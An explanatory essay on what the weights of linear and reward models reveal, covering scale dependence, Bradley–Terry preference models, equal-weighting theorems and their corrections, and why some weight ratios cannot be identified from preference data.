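# What learned weights reveal when many weight vectors predict equally well

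## What a learned weight is, and what reading priorities from it assumes

A linear model scores things by multiplying each of their attributes by a number, called a weight, and adding up the products. Universities have used such sums to screen applicants, agencies use them to rank countries, and AI developers use them to train chatbots. For example, a reward model learns from human or AI judgments to score another model's responses. Suppose its score is 0.6 times a rating of helpfulness plus 0.2 times a rating of harmlessness. Whether these weights mean that the reward model values helpfulness three times as much as harmlessness depends on the scales of the ratings, the responses in the data, what "values" means here, and whether quite different weights would have predicted the judgments about as well.

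People often read weights as priorities, and those who build weighted scores often invite this reading. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) posits an ideal weight for each quality of a response, such as factual accuracy or politeness, and treats that weight as the quality's importance in the comparison at hand. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) describe a procedure in which experts divide 100 tokens among the variables of an index, giving more to the more important ones. Developers also choose weights when they combine several rewards. In *PoEM*, for instance, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained a language model on a sum that gave helpfulness a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25. The researchers knew what they meant by those weights because they chose them. When a training procedure or a regression produces the weights, nobody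 has chosen them to express priorities, so a reader has to work out what they show.

### Weights, units and standardising

Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the attributes of the thing to be scored. A linear model computes

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

sometimes plus a constant. The list of numbers from w₁ to wₖ is the weight vector, and the weighted sum is the composite. Each weight has an exact meaning inside the formula: it is the amount by which the composite changes when its attribute rises by one unit and the other attributes stay where they are. The trouble starts with "one unit".

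Suppose raters mark helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to 10. Response A gets 7 and 4, so its score is 0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.0. Response B gets 5 and 8, so its score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.6. If someone instead records harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 1, its ratings shrink to a tenth of their size, and its weight must grow tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, to keep the scores the same.

| Scale for harmlessness | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Score of A | Score of B |
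|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Depending on the scale, helpfulness has three times the weight of harmlessness, less than a third of it, or thirty times as much, yet the scores stay the same. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, gives the everyday example of an analyst who switches a person's height from centimetres to metres, which inflates its coefficient. The increase is a hundredfold. Raw weights are comparable only where the attributes share a meaningful unit, and a point of helpfulness is not naturally equivalent to a point of harmlessness.

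The usual remedy is to standardise each attribute: subtract its average from each value, then divide the result by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread around the average. The new weight, which equals the raw weight times the standard deviation, gives the change in score per standard deviation of the attribute. Analysts who standardise the outcome as well also divide this weight by the outcome's standard deviation. A common alternative is to subtract the attribute's lowest value and divide by its range, so that every attribute runs from 0 to 1. Both methods make the choice of unit irrelevant, but Paruolo and colleagues point out that attributes that all run from 0 to 1 can still differ a good deal in spread.

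Even equal weights mean little unless the attributes are on a common scale. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared two applicants to graduate school, one with an admission test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. If the raw numbers are added, the test score decides which applicant ranks higher. Yet the gap in grades covers two fifths of the range among viable applicants, and the gap in test scores covers less than a quarter. Dawes called equal weighting of such raw figures "nonsensical". Equal weights, also known as unit weights, therefore means giving every attribute the same weight after the analyst has put them all on a common scale and oriented each so that higher values go with better outcomes.

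Standardised weights depend on the sample. If a reward model's raw weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the ratings in some set of responses have standard deviations of 1 and 3 points respectively, both standardised weights are 0.6 and the model appears to treat the two qualities alike. If removing the most harmful responses reduces the standard deviation of harmlessness to half a point, the standardised weights become 0.6 and 0.1, although the model has not changed. Grömping considers the rescaling artificial and doubts that standardised coefficients measure either an attribute's underlying influence or its share of the variation in the outcome.

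### Fitting weights and checking them

Fitted weights are chosen from data to predict as well as possible, usually by minimizing the sum of squared prediction errors. Dawes called models with such weights proper and models with weights from any other source improper, whether that source was intuition, a random draw or a decision to weight everything equally.

Comparing the two kinds requires a measure of accuracy, and most of this literature uses the correlation between the composite and the outcome. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 means no linear relation. For a model fitted by least squares, the square of this correlation is R², or explained variance, the share of the outcome's variation that the predictions account for. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variance, and one of 0.2 to 4%.

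Accuracy on the data used to fit the weights overstates accuracy on new cases, because a fitting procedure adapts to chance patterns in its sample as well as to real regularities. Researchers therefore hold out some cases, fit the weights on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out cases. High accuracy on those cases shows that the predictions generalize, but not that the weights are the only ones that would predict well. Other weights often would too, because predictive accuracy tends to fall very little as weights move away from their best values, which is called the flat maximum effect.

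### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Reward models usually learn from choices. In the standard procedure, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model learns a scoring function r that makes those choices likely, and reinforcement learning then adjusts a language model towards responses with high scores. What connects scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Its formula is

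P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Responses A and B above differ by 0.4, so the formula predicts that judges choose A about 60% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Fang and colleagues therefore describe the model as identifiable only up to an additive constant, meaning that we can infer the difference between two rewards from choices, but not their absolute values.

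If the reward is itself a weighted sum, each weight describes how the odds of a choice change with one feature. One more point of helpfulness multiplies the odds that judges prefer a response by e^0.6, about 1.8, and one more point of harmlessness multiplies them by e^0.2, about 1.2. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a model of this form to votes from a French government website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. In their model, a coefficient gives the association between the vote and a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature such as the use of bold text. The overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. Multiplying both of our weights by ten leaves every ranking the same but raises the predicted chance that A beats B from 60% to 98%.

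Most reward models for chatbots are neural networks, not two-term sums, so a figure like 0.6 needs further explanation. Sometimes the designers score responses on named criteria and use one set of weights to combine the scores into the reward, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes as common. In other cases, an analyst regresses a finished network's scores on attributes of the responses. Both methods give a reward coefficient, the weight that a reward model puts on a named attribute or internal feature.

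### Four readings of one weight

The statement "the model values helpfulness three times as much" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

Taken most literally, a priority read from learned weights describes the arithmetic that the model performs. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and harmlessness 0.2, a response that loses one point of helpfulness needs three more points of harmlessness to keep its score. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a decision maker's trade-offs in the same terms, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a shortfall on another. A priority, in this sense, is how much loss in one attribute offsets a given gain in another. Establishing the exchange rate requires the parameters, the units, and some assurance that the score is linear in those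 attributes. The linearity requirement is easy to forget when the weights come from a regression on a neural network's scores, since the network's own exchange rate may differ from prompt to prompt.

The claim may instead be about how much the scores in a particular body of data depend on helpfulness. That depends on the spread of the attributes and the correlations between them as well as on the weights. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives publications, teaching and administration a weight of one third each. The three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. Publications then account for seven ninths of the variance of the composite and each of the others for one ninth. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, which must be a slip, because the shares of uncorrelated attributes have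 to sum to one.) Standardising the attributes removes this imbalance, but correlations can still produce another. If all three have equal variance and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the composite's squared correlation is 0.66 with teaching and 0.23 with publications. By this measure teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications, although their weights are equal.

Psychometricians distinguish an attribute's effective weight from its nominal weight, the one in the formula. In its simplest form, the effective weight is the nominal weight multiplied by how much the attribute's measured value varies, and it expresses how far the attribute moves the score. Grömping reports another measure, by Achen, that multiplies each coefficient by the attribute's average. For the same reward model, if responses average 5 for helpfulness and 7.5 for harmlessness, Achen's measure gives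 3.0 and 1.5, a ratio of two to one. Grömping judges that no measure of variable importance yet has a convincing theoretical basis. Any statement about how much a score depends on an attribute also holds only for the data behind it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regresses a reward on features of text and notes that its coefficients describe what earned reward among the responses its models happened to generate, and that a different pool of responses could give different ones.

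A third possible meaning is that the judges who supplied the data cared three times as much about helpfulness. Psychologists have long estimated weights from people's judgments by policy capturing, which regresses a person's judgments on the attributes of the things judged. But a weighted average can reproduce a person's judgments even though the person never computes one. Dawes cites Hoffman's term for such a formula, a "paramorphic" representation. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists several reasons why captured weights may differ from the priorities that people state. People may lack insight into what moves them. The analyst may have measured something other than what people had in mind, such as word count instead of informativeness. Or people's preferences may shift with the request, so that no single set of weights represents them. Evidence for a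 claim about judges should therefore include repeated judgments by the same people on responses whose attributes vary separately, those people's accounts of their aims, and a check that the measured attributes match the ones they perceive.

For AI safety the most consequential reading is about pursuit: a system optimised for this score would seek helpfulness at three times the rate of harmlessness. That does not follow from the weights alone. Developers usually train a language model to raise its reward while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. In the idealised case that Hamidieh and colleagues analyse, the best response to this objective is

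new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the starting model produces response B a hundred times as often as response A, whose reward is higher by 0.4. With β at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of A against B by e^4, about 55, and the trained model still produces B nearly twice as often. With β at 0.05 the factor is e^8, and A becomes about thirty times as frequent as B. The weights are identical in both cases.

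The effect of a weight also depends on how much room there is for improvement. If almost every response is already harmless, training can do little to increase harmlessness, whatever the weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that developers commonly set reward weights to encode priorities, but warn that when one objective is much easier than the others, training often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights. To learn what a system trained on the score pursues, researchers have to optimise the score and examine what the resulting system does, including with responses unlike any in the original data.

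All four readings assume that the data determine the weights to be 0.6 and 0.2 rather than some other pair. Weights are underdetermined when the available data cannot determine them closely but more or different data might. This is the case with the French votes, where Zilinskas and colleagues warn that length, bold text and lists tend to occur together, which makes their separate contributions hard to distinguish. Weights are non-identifiable when no amount of data of the given kind could determine them. For example, a weight on a property of the prompt cannot be learned from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, because that property is the same for both responses and cancels out of the difference.

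## Proofs that different weights can give nearly the same predictions

Overlapping attributes cause problems well beyond the French chatbot votes. For any linear model, a short formula gives the accuracy lost by using the wrong weights. When attributes are correlated, some weights can change a lot with almost no loss of accuracy, while other changes still reduce accuracy substantially.

### The cost of moving the weights

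Suppose an analyst standardises every attribute and the outcome y, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let b be the weight vector that predicts y best in the whole population, and let x′b stand for the composite b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ. Somebody now uses the weights b + γ instead, where γ lists the errors in the individual weights. The error of the prediction becomes

y − x′(b + γ) = (y − x′b) − x′γ.

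Squaring the right-hand side and averaging over all cases gives three terms. The average of (y − x′b)² is the error that remains even with the best weights. The cross term is −2 times the average of (y − x′b) multiplied by x′γ. It equals zero, because whatever the best weights leave unexplained is uncorrelated with every attribute. (If it did correlate with one of them, a change in that attribute's weight would reduce the error, and b would not be best.) That leaves the average of (x′γ)², which is the variance of a composite with weights γ:

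loss of explained variance = γ′Rγ = Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢγⱼρᵢⱼ.

Here R is the correlation matrix, the table of correlations ρᵢⱼ between each pair of attributes, with ones on its diagonal. It is not the R in R², the explained variance.

Once b is known, the accuracy lost to an error depends only on the error and on how the attributes correlate, not on the outcome. Errors enter as squares and products, so small ones reduce accuracy very little. The statistician Howard Wainer gives an example with a single attribute in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976). If its best weight is 0.9, it explains 81% of the variance, and any weight between 0.8 and 1 still explains at least 80%.

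With two attributes whose correlation is ρ, the loss is γ₁² + γ₂² + 2ργ₁γ₂. Raising one weight by g and lowering the other by g gives a loss of 2g²(1 − ρ), which approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1. Raising both by g gives a loss of 2g²(1 + ρ).

Suppose two attributes correlate at 0.8 and the best weight for each is 0.4. The best composite then explains 0.576 of the variance. Moving 0.158 from the second weight to the first gives weights of 0.558 and 0.242 and reduces the explained variance by 2 × 0.158² × 0.2, or about 0.01. The mirror-image weights, 0.242 and 0.558, predict equally well. The two composites correlate at 0.966, but someone who reads priorities from the first pair of weights will conclude that the first attribute counts 2.3 times as much as the second, and someone who reads them from the mirror image will conclude the reverse.

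If the attributes are normally distributed, two composites with correlation r put a random pair of cases in the same order with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π, or about 92% here. They can disagree only when one case is better on the first attribute and the other is better on the second. At this correlation between the attributes, about a fifth of all pairs conflict in this way, and the composites disagree on about two fifths of those. Hogarth and Karelaia derived the probability of choosing correctly between two options under regression weights and under equal weights, and they also list the correlation between attributes among the factors that affect it.

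The same shift of 0.158 becomes much more expensive when the correlation falls:

| Correlation between the attributes | Variance explained by the best weights | Loss from the shift | Share of explained variance lost after rescaling | Correlation with the mirror image | Random pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.966 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.05 | 13% | 0.730 | 76% |
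| −0.8 | 0.064 | 0.09 | 58% | −0.168 | 45% |

At −0.8, the loss exceeds all the variance that the best weights explain, so the shifted composite predicts worse than the plain average of the outcome. Part of this loss is overshooting, which can be corrected by multiplying the composite by a suitable constant. If only the ranking matters, this rescaling makes no difference, and the correlation is the better measure. In *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, Rozeboom (1979) uses the fact that the squared correlation of any composite with the outcome equals the variance that the best composite explains times the squared correlation between the two composites. At −0.8, the shift still removes more than half of the explained variance by this more lenient measure.

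Bradley–Terry models of paired choices behave similarly. Near the best weights, the average log-likelihood per comparison, a standard measure of fit, falls by roughly ½γ′Hγ. The matrix H replaces R and is computed from the differences between the two responses in each pair. How firmly the votes determine a trade-off therefore depends on whether the attributes differ in the same direction within pairs. H also weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice, so comparisons with p near 0 or 1 contribute little.

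The best weights are still unique in principle. As long as no attribute is an exact combination of the others, any error γ lowers the explained variance, and unlimited data would determine b exactly. But with a few hundred noisy cases, nobody can reliably detect a difference of 0.01 in explained variance. In the terms used so far, the weights are underdetermined but identifiable.

### From Wilks to Wainer

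Dawes credits Samuel Wilks with first pointing out that different composites of the same attributes correlate highly. *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (Wilks, 1938) is about mental tests. In Wainer's summary of the theorem, virtually any combination of attributes yields the same prediction if there are enough of them and they are intercorrelated.

This happens because the variance of a sum of k attributes includes k variances but k(k − 1) covariances. If the correlations are positive, the covariances soon make up most of the total as k grows, and if the correlations are also similar in size, the covariances' contribution depends mostly on the total weight and hardly on how it is divided. For example, when all the attributes correlate at 0.5 and two people each draw positive weights at random between zero and some maximum, their weighted sums will typically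 correlate at about 0.97 with ten attributes and 0.99 with fifty. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies the theorem to selection from the top of a ranked list and concludes that weights usually make little difference to the order.

Wilks's proof did not involve an outcome to predict. Bert Green connected it to regression in a 1974 manuscript, published in 1977, and Wainer says he borrowed heavily from that manuscript. He also reports that Green had warned against the extreme stance of Wainer's article, which was that unequal weights are very rarely needed when the only goal is prediction.

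Wainer's equal weights theorem concerns k uncorrelated, standardised attributes whose best weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the printed theorem, replacing all the weights with 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the variance on average. Without correlations, the loss γ′Rγ is the sum of the squared errors in the weights, so the expected loss is k times the average squared error of one weight. Wainer integrated γ² from −0.25 to 0.25 and got 1/96, but did not divide by the interval's length, 0.5, to get the average. The correct expected loss is k/48, which for three attributes is 6.25% of the variance instead of 3.1%. The same mistake affects the single-attribute example, where the interval has length 0.2 and the expected loss should be 0.0033 instead of the printed 0.00067.

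Fiji and Nijsse soon gave the correct factor in a footnote to *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses* (1977), a Dutch study of school data. Rozeboom cites a 1978 comment by Laughlin in *Psychological Bulletin* as the published correction, and Wainer returned to the subject in the same volume. But McClelland's *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (1978) still used the old figure, putting the expected loss for two attributes at no more than 2.1%, where k/48 gives 4.2%.

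More seriously, Rozeboom found that the theorem's premises can hold only for three attributes or fewer. When attributes are uncorrelated, the share of variance they explain is the sum of their squared weights, which cannot exceed 1. A weight drawn evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 has an average square of 13/48, about 0.27. Three such attributes explain 81% of the variance on average, and four would have to explain 108%.

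Wainer notes that any other interval of width 0.5 gives the same loss. A lower interval makes room for more attributes but weakens the conclusion. With weights between 0 and 0.5, each attribute explains only 1/12 of the variance on average, so a loss of 1/48 removes a quarter of the explained variance, compared with one thirteenth in the original interval. A loss that is small relative to the total variance can therefore be a substantial share of what the model explains.

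Wainer also states that the expected loss is considerably smaller if the attributes are correlated. By the measure used in the theorem, this is wrong. If the errors in the weights are independent of each other and average zero, each product γᵢγⱼ of two different errors also averages zero, so the correlations drop out of the expected loss, which stays at k/48. Positive correlation between two attributes reduces the loss when their weights err in opposite directions and increases it when they err in the same direction, and on average the two effects cancel. Positive correlation does reduce the share of explained variance lost, because positively correlated attributes with positive weights explain more variance together. For two attributes with best weights scattered around 0.5 as in the theorem, the expected loss is 7.7% of the expected explained variance at a correlation of 0, 4.4% at 0.8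 and 29% at −0.8.

Wainer's statement does hold for rankings, where only the relative sizes of the weights matter. If every pair of attributes has correlation ρ, the expected loss after the best rescaling is (k − 1)(1 − ρ)/48, which falls as the correlation rises.

Fiji and Nijsse already argued that when equal weights predict a pupil's type of secondary school almost as well as fitted ones, it is highly doubtful to claim that IQ is more important to the prediction than a language test. Their doubt is fair, but it does not apply equally to every comparison. Even when equal weights lose little accuracy overall, the data may determine one trade-off between attributes rather well and several others hardly at all. Identifying which trade-offs are well determined requires the correlations among the attributes.

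### How alike two composites must be

Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives a lower limit that requires no assumption about how the weights are distributed. Take k standardised attributes and two composites with non-negative weights that sum to 1. One has equal weights of 1/k and the other has arbitrary weights w. The proof is short:

1. The covariance of two composites is the sum, over all pairs of attributes, of the first composite's weight on one attribute, times the second's weight on the other, times the correlation between them.
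2. Each composite has a variance of at most 1, because no correlation exceeds 1 and the weights sum to 1.
3. The correlation equals the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Dividing a positive number by something no larger than 1 cannot reduce it, so the correlation is at least as large as the covariance.
4. Since one composite has equal weights, the covariance is an average of the row averages of R, with w as the weights of that average. It cannot be lower than the smallest row average.

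For two attributes that correlate at 0.8, both rows of the correlation matrix average 0.9, so any non-negative composite correlates at 0.9 or more with the equal-weight one. The true minimum can be higher. When all attributes correlate equally, it is the square root of the row average, here 0.949, and occurs when one attribute has all the weight. McClelland traces this result to Einhorn and Hogarth (1975). Step 3 also requires a non-negative covariance, so the limit fails when the smallest row average is below zero.

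How reassuring this limit is depends on the correlations between attributes. For two uncorrelated attributes the true minimum is 0.71, and a composite that correlates at 0.71 with the best one explains only half as much variance. The limit also applies only to comparisons with equal weights. In the example, two composites that each put all the weight on a different attribute correlate at 0.8 with each other, although each correlates at 0.949 with the equally weighted average. Dawes mentions that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the figure is 0.93, and if they correlate at −0.8, it is zero.

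Dawes uses a related argument to show why equal weights predict better than random weights. The average of several standardised attributes has a covariance with the outcome equal to the mean of their separate correlations with it, and a standard deviation of at most 1. If those correlations are positive, the average therefore correlates with the outcome at least as well as the attributes do on average. The same argument applies to a set of randomly weighted composites. Their average is in effect the equal-weight composite, so the equal-weight composite predicts better than a typical one in the set.

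Rozeboom wanted to know which properties of the weights and attributes decide whether weighting matters, and arrived at an approximation for standardised attributes with an average correlation of h:

squared correlation with the equal-weight composite ≈ 1 / (1 + v²(1 − α)), with α = kh / (1 + (k − 1)h).

The number v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average, so it measures how unequal the weights are. The number α is the coefficient alpha of test theory, which rises towards 1 as the number of attributes grows or the attributes become more alike. With twenty attributes and v² = 0.5, the squared correlation is about 0.92 if h = 0.2 and about 0.96 if h = 0.4.

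This describes a typical weight vector, but a particular one can do much worse. Rozeboom's approximate worst case replaces 1 − α with the ratio of the second principal component's variance to the first's. Principal components are the uncorrelated directions along which the attributes vary most, in descending order of variance. That ratio can be 0.5 or more even when α is close to 1.

Suppose twenty attributes form two blocks of ten, with correlations of 0.5 within each block and none between the blocks, and each attribute in the first block has three times the weight of each attribute in the second. The approximation gives a squared correlation of 0.97 between this weighted composite and the equal-weight composite, but the true value is 0.80, and adding more attributes to both blocks does not raise it. Redistributing weight within a block would change the scores very little. The balance between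 the blocks does affect the scores, and an analyst has a much better chance of recovering that balance from data than any of the twenty separate weights.

### Wrong signs and missing attributes

Hand's limit requires non-negative weights, and Wainer tells users to orient every attribute properly before adding them. In the two-attribute example, reversing the sign of the second weight changes it by 0.8 and raises the mean squared error by 0.64, which is more than the variance the best weights explain at any correlation below 1. The resulting composite, x₁ − x₂, is uncorrelated with the outcome. Wainer therefore advises against using any attribute whose direction is unknown.

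Giving one attribute's weight the wrong sign does less harm when the attributes are correlated. If ten uncorrelated attributes deserve equal weights and one has its sign reversed, the composite loses 36% of the explained variance. If every pair of attributes correlates at 0.5, it loses about 5%. In a model with many correlated attributes, a negative weight on one of them is therefore weak evidence that the attribute counts against a case.

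An attribute's best weight can also have the opposite sign from its correlation with the outcome. Suppose two attributes correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.7 and 0.4 with the outcome. The best weights are then 1.06 and −0.44, because the second attribute mainly serves to remove variation in the first that is unrelated to the outcome. This is called suppression. The best weights explain 56% of the variance, equal positive weights explain 34%, and the first attribute alone explains 49%. Fiji and Nijsse consider suppression rare, while Wainer recommends looking into it when negative weights persist.

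Leaving out an attribute is the same as setting its weight to zero, which increases the mean squared error by the square of that weight if the other weights stay fixed. Refitting the other weights recovers the part of the missing attribute's contribution that the remaining attributes can predict. If the analyst drops the second attribute in the example and refits the weight on the first, the model keeps 90% of its explained variance when the two attributes have a correlation of 0.8, 50% when the correlation is 0, and 10% when it is −0.8.

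The remaining weight rises from 0.4 to 0.72 when the attributes correlate at 0.8, stays at 0.4 when they are uncorrelated, and drops to 0.08 when they correlate at −0.8. A reader who does not know about the missing attribute could think the remaining one is nearly twice as important as it is, or almost irrelevant. High accuracy does not prevent this mistake, because the weight is most inflated in the model that lost the least accuracy. Hand's calculations also show that correlated attributes are redundant. Four attributes that each correlate at 0.5 with the outcome explain all of its variance if they are uncorrelated with each other, but only 27% if they correlate at 0.9 with each other, hardly more than the 25% that one explains alone.

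Rounding a small weight to zero can accidentally remove an attribute that matters. Rozeboom concludes that a second digit of precision in the weights is generally wasted, provided the attributes are fairly numerous, at least modestly alike and on suitable scales. Fiji and Nijsse rounded the raw weights in their school data and lost almost nothing with two decimals. With one decimal the loss was often unacceptable, because weights just below 0.05 became zero. The two findings are compatible because a small raw weight can matter when an attribute varies much more than the outcome. The outcome here, type of school, had a standard deviation of about 1.1, while many of the tests had standard deviations of around 10 points, so a raw weight of 0.04 on such a test corresponds to a standardised weight of about 0.36.

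### Options that force a conflict

McClelland accepts the mathematics of equal weighting but denies that it carries over from prediction to choice. A person choosing can discard any option that is no better than another on any attribute and worse on at least one. Among the remaining options, a gain on one attribute always means a loss on another. With two attributes, the ranking by one is then the reverse of the ranking by the other, whatever their correlation in the full set. Test scores and grades may be positively correlated among all applicants to a graduate school, but the hard decisions are between applicants with high scores and low grades and applicants with low scores and high grades.

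McClelland modelled the remaining options as points on the curve x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ = 1 to see how negative the correlations become. The correlation is −1 when a = 1 (a straight line), −0.93 when a = 2 (a quarter circle), and still −0.73 when a = 8, where one option comes close to the maximum on both attributes. With more attributes the correlations are weaker, since they cannot all be strongly negative at once, but in simulations their average stayed close to the lowest possible value. For eight attributes, McClelland calculates that the equal-weight composite can share as little as 3% of its variance with the true evaluations.

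If the options lie on the quarter circle and a person's true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variance in that person's evaluations. Once the larger weight exceeds 0.58, ignoring the other attribute gives a higher correlation with the evaluations than weighting the two equally.

But a poor correlation does not always mean a poor choice. On the same quarter circle, the best option scores 0.95 and 0.32 on the two attributes and is worth 0.79 at the true weights. Equal weights select the option that scores 0.71 on both, which is worth 0.71, or 90% of the maximum. Reversed weights select an option worth 0.47, a loss of 40%. Any estimate of the smaller weight between 0.1 and 0.4 would have selected an option worth at least 95% of the maximum. These percentages depend on where the scale has its zero. Measured from the worst option on the arc, which is worth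 0.25, equal weights lose 15% of the attainable range instead of 10%. Equal weights do worse when the trade-off is steeper, and McClelland finds losses of up to 46.7%.

Dawes and McClelland draw opposite lessons from the Denver police department's choice of handgun ammunition. Hammond and Adelman (1976) had experts rate 80 bullets, then weighted stopping effectiveness and the avoidance of injury equally. Dawes counts the result as a success for equal weighting because the chosen bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them. McClelland calculated that, whatever the weights, only three of the 80 bullets could rank first, and that the choice among these three is sensitive to the weights. For someone who gives stopping effectiveness a weight of 0.7, the bullet chosen by equal weighting has only 65% of the best bullet's value. McClelland's argument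 is stronger, because any positive weights would rank a bullet that is better on every attribute above the standard one, so comparing those two bullets doesn't test the weights.

McClelland recommends ranking the attributes by importance and deriving the weights from the ranks. For example, the Automobile Club of Southern California had set weights for eleven attributes of cars. Equal weights selected a car worth 59 points under the club's system, while rank-based weights selected the club's first choice, worth 68. Decision makers can be asked directly for such a ranking. The advice is less helpful to someone who has to infer the ranking from data, because the mirror-image composites show that predictions don't determine the order of importance when attributes are positively correlated.

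Conflicting options are therefore also the best evidence about a trade-off. In a regression, the variance of the estimated difference between two weights is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two attributes. With equal noise, an analyst needs nine times as many cases at a correlation of 0.8 as at −0.8 to estimate that difference equally precisely. The sum of the two weights, however, is harder to estimate when the correlation is negative. At −0.8, raising both weights by 0.158 reduces the explained share of the variance by only 0.01. Data made up of conflicts alone therefore determine the balance between two attributes well but leave their joint importance uncertain.

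## Proofs that some weights cannot be settled by any amount of data

No number of cases can separate two weight vectors that predict exactly equally well, so the weights are non-identifiable. If the two predict only almost equally well, more cases, or cases with sharper conflicts, will eventually separate them. In some exact ties, the scores differ only by a shift or a rescaling, which leaves the ratio between two weights unchanged, but in others that ratio can take almost any value.

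### Constants, scale and sign

Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, and add to it any quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers A to B becomes

σ([r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)]) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

so no prediction changes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that both rewards also lead to the same language model under the usual objective with its drift penalty. The extra term multiplies the odds of every response to x by the same factor, e^(f(x)/β), and the factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to 1.

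If the reward is 0.6 times helpfulness plus 0.2 times harmlessness, this tie doesn't affect the three-to-one ratio between the weights, but it does rule out comparing scores across prompts. A score of 5 for a medical answer and 3 for a poem does not mean that the medical answer is better. A developer who discards every response that scores below 4 is relying on a cutoff that the preference data doesn't determine.

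More generally, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comparisons can identify only those changes in the parameters that affect differences in reward. This can leave the ratios between weights undetermined. Suppose an analyst records what share of each response consists of facts, examples and caveats. The shares always sum to 1, so adding the same number to all three weights raises every score equally. Weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 therefore fit exactly as well as 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, although facts count three times as much as examples in the first set and about 1.7 times as much in the second. The difference between those two weights is 0.4 in both sets, and only differences matter here because one share can grow only if another shrinks.

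The scale of the rewards is tied to the noise in the judge's choices. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the noise explicit: a judge adds a random error of scale τ to the utility u of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A is

σ((u(A) − u(B)) / τ).

Doubling both u and the noise scale τ leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. A judge with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and a noise scale of 1 therefore chooses with the same probabilities as one with weights of 1.2 and 0.4 and a noise scale of 2. The standard formula sets τ to 1, so the fitted coefficients are the weights divided by the noise scale. If one reward model's coefficients are all twice another's, its judges may have cared more or may just have been more consistent.

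Despite this tie, the data can still determine the ratios between weights as long as τ is the same in every comparison. If judges are twice as noisy on pairs that differ in harmlessness as on pairs that differ in helpfulness, the fitted weight on harmlessness drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the harmlessness weight rises from three to six.

Even the sign of the weights can be impossible to determine from data. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiply the reward difference between two options by a trust coefficient for each judge, which is negative for judges who systematically prefer the worse option. Reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust coefficients together leaves every probability the same. The ratios between the weights also stay the same, but desirable qualities become undesirable and vice versa.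 The researchers choose between the two solutions by assuming that reliable judges outnumber adversarial ones. In synthetic experiments where this was true, their method found the correct sign in about 99% of settings.

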